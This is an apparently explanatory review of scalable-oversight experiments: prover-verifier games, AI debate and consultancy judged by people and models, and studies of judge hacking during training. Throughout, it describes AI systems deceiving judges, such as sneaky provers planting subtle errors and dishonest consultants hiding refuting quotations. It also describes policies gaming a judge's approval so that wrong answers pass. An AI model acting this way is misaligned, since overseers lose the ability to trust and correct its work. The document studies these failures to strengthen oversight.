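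Kenton and colleagues found that training overrode an instruction to deceive, but this may not hold for a proposer that deceives only on a rare topic. Alice, the model given that instruction, had it on every problem, so training could correct her in every batch. Training would correct the rarer deception far less often, and the proposer's rising accuracy on other topics could hide it.

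## Whether human judges could still tell

Language models judged nearly all the games and debates described so far. They are cheap and fast, but oversight is meant to help people, who may miss different errors than models do. Among the training experiments, only the one by Kirchner and colleagues showed people the outputs of successive rounds. People found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge as training went on. They also seemed to find the sneaky prover's errors harder to catch, but that result comes from a much weaker study.

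### Forty-five seconds per solution

In the main study, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors whether solutions to grade-school math problems were correct. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. The researchers told them to be lenient about language and focus on the mathematics. In one sample task, they had to check a solution for the total weight of five animals and a container. The solution correctly gives 260 pounds, although it includes the statement "the pink frog is a green toad".

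The solutions came from the original model, a prover trained only to reach correct answers, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. For each prover and problem, the experimenters took one correct and one incorrect solution, dropping problems that yielded only one kind, so someone guessing would be right about half the time. They assigned solutions to contractors at random, limited each person to four hours, and did not tell anyone which verdicts were right. They collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

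Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. Since the contractors' accuracy rose to reach that level, solutions from the early rounds must have been harder to judge than the original model's.

When the prover was trained only for correctness, its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on problems that the prover often got wrong.

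The random assignment makes the helpful prover's trend fairly convincing, because a tired contractor was as likely to see an early solution as a late one. The mix of problems could still have changed between rounds, since some problems would have dropped out once the prover solved them every time. But the remaining problems would tend to be harder, so this probably doesn't explain why judging became easier.

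This study provides little evidence about deception, however, because the helpful prover's wrong solutions were honest mistakes.

### A pilot that mixed up rounds and time

The evidence about sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had one minute to judge each solution. They labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell over the training rounds.

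The contractors judged all the round 0 solutions first, then those from round 1, and so on over about a month, so any change in the contractors would look like a change in the solutions. Fatigue or boredom would lower accuracy in later rounds and could create a decline even if the sneaky prover had not improved. Practice would hide some of a real decline, because contractors might learn to check arithmetic faster or become more suspicious.

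An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose contractors catch 80% of sneaky solutions in round 0 and three percentage points fewer in each later round:

| Round | Observed | Without fatigue that costs 3 points a round | Without practice that adds 3 points a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 77% | 80% | 74% |
| 2 | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 71% | 80% | 62% |

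The same observations could mean that the sneaky prover became no harder to catch, or that it improved twice as fast as it seemed to. The contractors' learning could also exaggerate a decline in their accuracy. After weeks of seeing crude errors, they might look mainly for obvious nonsense and skim past a mistranslated sentence they would have caught on the first day.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the pilot and call its results "potentially flawed". But their abstract presents the findings for the helpful and sneaky provers side by side without mentioning that they come from different studies.

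Two other results offer some support for the sneaky finding. The same ten contractors also judged solutions from three rounds of the goodharting experiment, in which the prover earned reward only for convincing the verifier, and their accuracy showed no significant change. If fatigue alone had caused the decline on sneaky solutions, accuracy should have fallen here too, unless the goodharting solutions were becoming easier to judge. GPT-4's ratings, which the contractors' fatigue can't have affected, also suggest that the flaws became more isolated.

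Neither result settles the question. A small study can easily miss a change in accuracy, and a solution that GPT-4 rates as mostly sound may still contain an error obvious to a person. Mixing the rounds in random order, as in the main study, would have removed the problem.

The pilot also provided the human evidence for two other claims about the prover-verifier game: that iterative goodharting did not make solutions easier for people to judge, and that a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that people found hard to judge. The published samples of poor writing offer some independent support for the second claim.

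### People judging debates about a story

Khan and colleagues tested their strengthened debaters on people as well as models. They recruited 30 judges through an annotation company and kept 21 after a training and testing phase. They chose judges who tended to agree with the others and explained their verdicts well, to avoid selecting for accuracy.

In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions about stories they could not read. GPT-4-Turbo, using best-of-16 selection, argued both sides of each debate and also acted as the consultant. The judges either read a finished transcript or took part by asking questions. They received no feedback after their initial training.

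| What the judge saw | Human accuracy | GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People did better than the model in every condition, and their advantage was largest in consultancy. They were slightly underconfident after debates, whereas the model judges were overconfident. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts on finished debates in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were right. Asking questions did not make people more accurate at judging debates.

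The 161 wrong verdicts show how deception succeeded. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge could not get the dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive evidence. The consultant quoted genuine passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that refuted it, and the judge had no way of knowing whether contrary evidence existed.

An opponent can supply that missing evidence only if it finds it. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had used the story poorly, often by overlooking a quotation that would have settled the question. In 26%, it had not responded adequately to its opponent. Judges missed or misread something in 25% (a debate could have more than one problem). Most failures therefore involved a weak honest case, so the dishonest side could win without getting better at lying.

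This matches what the judges reported. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The results for human judges, like those for model judges, may therefore not carry over to tasks with no hidden text.

### Weaker and stronger debaters

Khan and colleagues varied debater strength for human judges too, though less systematically than for model judges. In a separate experiment with 519 verdicts, people judged Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16. Both debaters had lower Elo ratings from the model judges than the GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main test.

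People were less accurate when judging debates between copies of either weaker model than in any of the GPT-4 experiments. Model judges also tended to be more accurate with stronger debaters. In consultancy, the gap between people's accuracy with honest and dishonest consultants was smaller for the weaker models, so GPT-4-Turbo seems to have been more persuasive when it had no opponent.

People were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though their ratings from model judges differed by 139 points. Claude 2.1 was rated only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo, yet human accuracy differed noticeably between those two. These ratings may therefore be a poor guide to how a debater affects human accuracy.

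The experiments also used different questions, because a judge who had seen one debate about a story could not fairly judge another. Some of the difference may therefore come from question difficulty. The weaker debaters also came last, after the judges had been working for about two months. Fatigue could explain the lower accuracy, although practice should have made those debates easier to judge.

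Stronger selection among the GPT-4 debaters made no obvious difference to human judges' accuracy. In several smaller experiments before the main test, Khan and colleagues changed the GPT-4 version, prompts, word limits and strength of selection. Accuracy on finished debates stayed between 86% and 92%, and the first of these experiments used no selection. Because so many things changed at once, we can't conclude from this range that selection has no effect on people, but it is hard to attribute the high accuracy in the main test to best-of-16 selection.

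Each debater also faced a copy of itself, so the experiments don't show how people would fare if only the dishonest side improved.

### People who start with the wrong belief

Judges in story experiments usually begin with no opinion. Michael and colleagues warned that they had not tested debate on judges with strong existing views, and that it might work differently on political or ethical questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) addressed part of this gap by having people judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics each gained about seven points.

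In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar subjects. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the 507 participants began with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

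Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. There was no hidden text, so the debaters' advantage had to come from greater knowledge or ability. Each person saw only one debate, which rules out the practice and fatigue that affected the pilot by Kirchner and colleagues. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Other participants questioned a single consultant instead of reading a debate.

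Carro and colleagues also ran the test with model judges, some of which had instructions to hold a true or false belief about the topic:

| Judge and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
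| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |
| GPT-4o with assigned beliefs, debate | 53.8% | 60.9% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with assigned beliefs, debate | 50.3% | 60.1% | Yes |

The human result is encouraging but less secure than the 16-point gain suggests. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right afterwards. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the gain could have come from people giving up a wrong belief and guessing. If all 92 had guessed after the debate, the share who were right would be at least this far from 50% about one time in six.

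Other participants read a debate and then discussed it in groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, before any discussion. Accuracy after debate was 61.3% when they were combined with the first group, which would be hard to explain by guessing. The discussion did not improve accuracy, but counting votes in groups of people who had read the same debate raised it from 43.1% to 62.5%.

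The results for models are more mixed than the paper's title implies, as three of the five in the table improved significantly. The comparison with people is also uneven, because most of the models without assigned beliefs already answered most questions correctly and had less room to improve. A model instructed to hold a false belief may also differ from a person who is mistaken, since the model may keep giving the false answer because it was told to.

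Even so, the variation between judges is a good reason not to treat a model judge as a stand-in for people. The same debaters helped people and GPT-5.2 but made a small model much less accurate. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge "important disanalogies" between their 2026 experiment, which used a weak model as the judge, and people overseeing superhuman AI.

The format of the debate may also limit what a judge, human or model, can learn. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines those limits.

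### Which findings follow the deceiver through training

Most of the evidence on human judges comes from tests of models at a single point, with no training under way. These tests can show that debate helped people against a particular dishonest debater, but not whether more training would make that debater harder to catch.

| Finding about people | Source | Evidence about change |
|---|---|---|
| The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge | Kirchner and colleagues, main study | Successive rounds, randomly assigned |
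| The sneaky prover's errors became harder to catch | Kirchner and colleagues, pilot | Successive rounds, shown in order over a month |
| Training only for correctness made solutions harder to judge | Kirchner and colleagues, main study | Different points in one training run |
| Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts | Khan and colleagues | Different models on different questions, with no training |
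| Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy | Khan and colleagues | Snapshot |
| Debate corrected mistaken beliefs | Carro and colleagues | Snapshot |

The evidence that training makes deception harder for people to spot therefore comes from ten contractors in a study with a flawed design. There is no such evidence for debate. Arnesen and colleagues, Wells and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues all trained debaters against model judges, and none tested whether people found the later versions easier or harder to judge.

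## What a few rounds cannot show

Most of these experiments followed the deceptive player for only a short time. They also measured time differently, so five rounds of a prover-verifier game, 100 steps of reinforcement learning and best-of-20 selection can't be compared directly. The table shows how far each main experiment went. It includes two experiments without an opponent, one by Zhou and one by Wang (2026) in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, because they give the clearest evidence of when a judge starts to fail. A dash means the number of runs is unclear or doesn't apply.

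| Study | Length | Independent runs | Do the player's weights carry over? | Does the judge keep learning? | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | 5 rounds in the robustness tests | Not reported | No, both models restart each round | Yes | Steps needed to fool the verifier, subtlety of flaws, human accuracy |
| Khan and colleagues | Best-of-n, up to 32 | – | No training | No | Persuasiveness, judge accuracy |
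| Arnesen and colleagues | 2 iterations | – | No, the second restarts with more data | No | Win rate, judge accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment | Best-of-n, up to 20 | – | No training | No | Accuracy of selected solutions |
| Wells and colleagues | About 100 steps | 1 | Yes | No | Accuracy of solutions and verdicts |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Shown as a percentage of the run | 3 without a critic, 4 with one | Yes | No | Accuracy of solutions, judge's Matthews coefficient |
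| Zhou | 2 iterations, 5 in a longer test | 3, or 5 with a second model | Yes | No, the model judges itself | Acceptance rate, true accuracy |
| Wang | 150 to 250 steps | 2 to 4 per pairing | Yes | No | Share of wrong answers accepted, true accuracy |

In none of these experiments does the deceptive player keep its skills while the judge learns from known answers.

### What a clean run excludes

Suppose that deception fails at first, and that each round brings the same independent chance, p, of a switch to successful deception. The chance of getting through k rounds without a switch is then (1 − p)^k. At 95% confidence, a clean run rules out a value of p only if that value would have made the run less than 5% likely. It therefore excludes only values above

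1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Clean rounds | Largest chance per round not excluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

So two clean rounds are compatible with a switch in three out of every four rounds. For long runs the bound is close to 3/k, so halving it takes about twice as many rounds.

The bound is the largest plausible value of p, which need not be the most likely one. If we start by treating every value of p as equally likely, then after five clean rounds the chance of five more is 6/11, or 55%. But the chance that every round through round 50 is clean is only 12%.

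The calculation also assumes that someone would notice the switch. If the checks catch successful deception only half the time, five clean rounds exclude only values of p above 90%. The judge's scores can't serve as the check, since they go up when deception succeeds.

This bound best fits a debate in which the judge has not yet been fooled. It is less relevant to the early rounds of Kirchner and colleagues' game, where the sneaky prover succeeded and the open question was whether it would stop succeeding.

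### Why the chance does not stay constant

When the deceptive player keeps its weights and the judge is frozen, p will tend to rise, because training makes any tactic that fools the judge more common. Suppose the chance of a switch is 0.1% in the first round and doubles every round. There would be a 97% chance of no switch in the first five rounds, but a 71% chance of at least one in rounds 6 to 10. In round 10 alone the chance would be 51%, which is above the 45% upper bound estimated from five clean rounds. The bound would be too low because it assumes p stays constant, while the early rounds were clean only because the player had not learned much yet.

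Retraining the verifier has the opposite effect. If the prover restarts each round and only the verifier improves, p should fall and the bound will be too pessimistic. But this may not last. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on a fixed amount of data, so each earlier round's share shrinks as rounds accumulate. If earlier provers supplied half the data, each of four provers would contribute 12.5% of the total, but each of 50 would contribute only 1%. Five rounds cannot show whether a verifier trained this way would still reject the first prover's tricks after 50.

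Rounds are also not independent, because they share a starting model, a set of problems and often a judge. A weakness that goes undetected in one round may go undetected in the next for the same reason. Running more random seeds reduces the effect of chance in sampling, but it does not change what the rounds share.

### Restarts, stopping rules and tuning

Because the provers restart each round, none would train for more than 8,000 steps, even though five rounds of 8,000 would total 40,000. The experiment tests a series of verifiers, each against a prover trained for only one round, rather than one long optimisation.

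In their main run, Kirchner and colleagues also stopped each round once the sneaky prover's scores had caught up with the helpful prover's, so the run can't show what happens after deception succeeds. With more training, the sneaky prover's scores might have risen far above the helpful prover's, or the flaws in its solutions might have become crude again once the verifier was accepting them.

The stopping rule also makes the growing subtlety of the flaws harder to interpret. Later sneaky provers trained for longer before they reached the stopping point, so the extra training could account for some of the change. Stopping every round at the same step would help separate this effect from that of a better verifier. Kirchner and colleagues ran some rounds for a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps and saw no qualitative difference in how training went. This suggests that the general pattern doesn't depend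 on the stopping rule, but their subtlety ratings come from the run with early stopping.

They also tuned the mixture of training data according to whether robustness rose across rounds. If the time an attack takes varied purely at random, five rounds would come out in strictly increasing order once in 120 tries, and someone who tried ten mixtures would find at least one such sequence about 8% of the time. Under a looser standard, such as the last round taking longer than the first, a single mixture would succeed by chance half the time. Tuning may well have found a mixture that really works, but the upward trend then describes a tuned version of the game. A developer without known answers could not tune it in the same way, because measuring robustness requires knowing which solutions are wrong.

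Kenton and colleagues made a comparable choice when they added word limits after seeing the critic take over without them. Their main debate curve also pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, so a collapse in one run would lower the pooled accuracy by only about a quarter of that run's drop. They checked the runs separately and found them similar. They used the same answers to locate each run's peak and to estimate its accuracy there, which probably makes all the peaks look slightly too high.

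### Hacking within one iteration

The self-play experiment that Zhou published in July 2026 had no quiet period. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school mathematics problems, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Preference training moved it towards answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. Each iteration used only 128 questions and at most 96 updates. A hidden check against the known answers measured accuracy but did not affect training.

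After one iteration, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by about three points. The inflated pass rate therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from preference training in general.

Over five iterations the pass rate stayed around 90% and accuracy remained flat. The later iterations look stable, but by then there was little left to exploit. If a is the share of answers that are correct, then

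pass rate − a = (1 − a) × false acceptance rate − a × false rejection rate ≤ 1 − a.

At 20% accuracy the gap cannot exceed 80 points, and it had already reached 74. So a flat gap can mean that the judge is holding up, or that it already accepts nearly everything. Someone who began measuring after the first iteration and had no known answers to compare with could not tell which.

The same formula limits how large the gap can be on easy questions. Zhou kept accuracy low by not letting the model reason at length. In a test where it could, its accuracy was 84% before self-play, so the gap could be at most 16 points. The observed gap was 9. A judge that looks dependable on questions the model usually gets right may fail when developers move on to harder ones.

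In a repeat of the experiment with a different model, Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. If three in five is the true rate, a researcher who does a single run has a 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With three runs, the chance falls to about 6%.

Zhou also tried a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted the answer only if it matched the judge's own. Used as the reward in three runs of two iterations each, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts its false acceptance rate in those iterations below about 1% at 95% confidence. The rate could still be higher by iteration 20, and checking more answers from the first two iterations would not rule that out.

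The judge's independence gives a reason to expect this result to last, which a short run can't. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, however long training continues. But this argument depends on a judge that can solve the problems, as Zhou's could 93% of the time, and debate is meant for judges that can't.

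### How long a judge holds out

In October 2026, Wang asked whether the timing of judge hacking depends on the gap in capability between the judge and the model in training (the "policy"), or on the capability of the judge itself. Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using frozen judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 42 runs covered 12 pairings of policy and judge. The judges had to answer yes or no without writing out any reasoning.

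Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. If f₀ is the share of wrong solutions it accepted at the start and f is the share it accepts later, the "fooled fraction" is

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀).

The measure h is 0 at the start and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong solution. Wang counted hacking as begun once h reached 0.5 and stayed there for two consecutive five-step windows. The results below are for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The ROC AUC measures how well the judge initially ranked correct solutions above wrong ones.

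| Judge | ROC AUC at the start | Step at which h reached 0.5, by run | Average h in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 18, 21 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 15, 23, 19, 20 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 26, 44, 45, 45 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 26, 25, 22, 26 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 56, 40, 48, 34 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27, 23, 21, 34 | 0.82 |
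| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 119, none by 150, none by 150, none by 250 | 0.37 |

With the two weakest judges, hacking appeared after about 20 steps. With the strongest judge, none of the four runs showed hacking by this measure in the first 100 steps, but one did at step 119, so stopping at step 100 would have missed it.

The length of the quiet stretch also depends on the threshold. The strongest judge in the table typically took 49 steps to reach h = 0.3 and an estimated 192 to reach 0.5. The judge was gradually getting worse throughout, but the higher threshold made this look like a long period of safety.

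Training accuracy was a poor warning sign. It rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang checked four of these and found that accuracy rose mostly because the policy's random samples came to match the answers it was already most likely to give. Those answers did not detectably improve. In 33 of the 42 runs, h passed 0.3 before training accuracy peaked.

If the capability gap determined how soon a judge was fooled, a judge further ahead of its policy should take longer to fool. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this. In one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was further ahead of the smaller policy, in both size and measured skill, than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger policy. But the 3-billion-parameter judge was fooled after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the other. The second comparison gave a result in the same direction. Judges with a higher initial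 ROC AUC tended to be hacked less deeply in the end.

This favours the view that the judge's own capability matters most, but Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy. The smaller judge solved about as many problems as its policy (58.5% against 61%), so the experiment did not test a judge clearly less capable than the model it oversees.

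The two explanations imply different results for other policies and judges. If the gap matters, the quiet stretch will get shorter as policies improve against a fixed judge, and results with today's models will be too reassuring. If the judge's capability matters, the quiet stretch may stay about as long for a stronger policy, but it will not carry over to a weaker judge, or perhaps even to an equally large one from another family. Neither Zhou nor Wang gave the judge an opponent's objections, so their timings are not forecasts for debate.

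Wang's measurements also help to put best-of-n selection in perspective. Selection can move a model's outputs away from the original distribution by a KL divergence of at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 2.0 for n = 20 and 2.5 for n = 32. In the first comparison above, the policies had moved by about 5 to 7 in one pairing and 13.5 to 15.8 in the other when h reached 0.3. The comparison is rough, because selection changes outputs only according to the judge's score, while reinforcement learning also causes changes that do nothing to fool the judge. Selection can certainly reveal hacking. When Zhou let a judge choose among 16 programs instead of taking one, the gap between its approval and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points. But a quiet result at n = 20 covers only a short distance from the original model. Arcadia Alignment noticed that accuracy in some of its tests with a critic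 was starting to bend down as selection increased, and thought this might be an early sign of hacking.

### Evidence that deception had levelled off

Some results support limited extrapolation. Kirchner and colleagues separately trained three kinds of attacker, and all three tended to need more steps against later verifiers. This partly answers the concern about tuning. If the chosen data mixture had only looked good by luck, its advantage should have shrunk when the researchers measured robustness again using new attackers with different rewards. But the attackers shared a starting model, a training algorithm and a limit on steps, so all three could miss the same trick if the original model almost never produced it.

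In the matches that Kenton and colleagues ran between neighbouring checkpoints, the players kept everything they had learned. Neither player improved consistently after about 40% of the run, so the apparent plateau covers more than half of training. The judge's verdicts still tracked the truth, so this plateau, unlike the flat line in Zhou's experiment, was not caused by a judge that was already accepting nearly everything.

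Even so, these matches could have missed a player that gained 10 Elo points in every 5% of the run. If it began even with its opponent, it would win only 51.4% of the time after one such interval. Over the twelve intervals from 40% of the run to the end, it would gain 120 points, enough to win two-thirds of its matches against the opponent it had faced when the plateau began.
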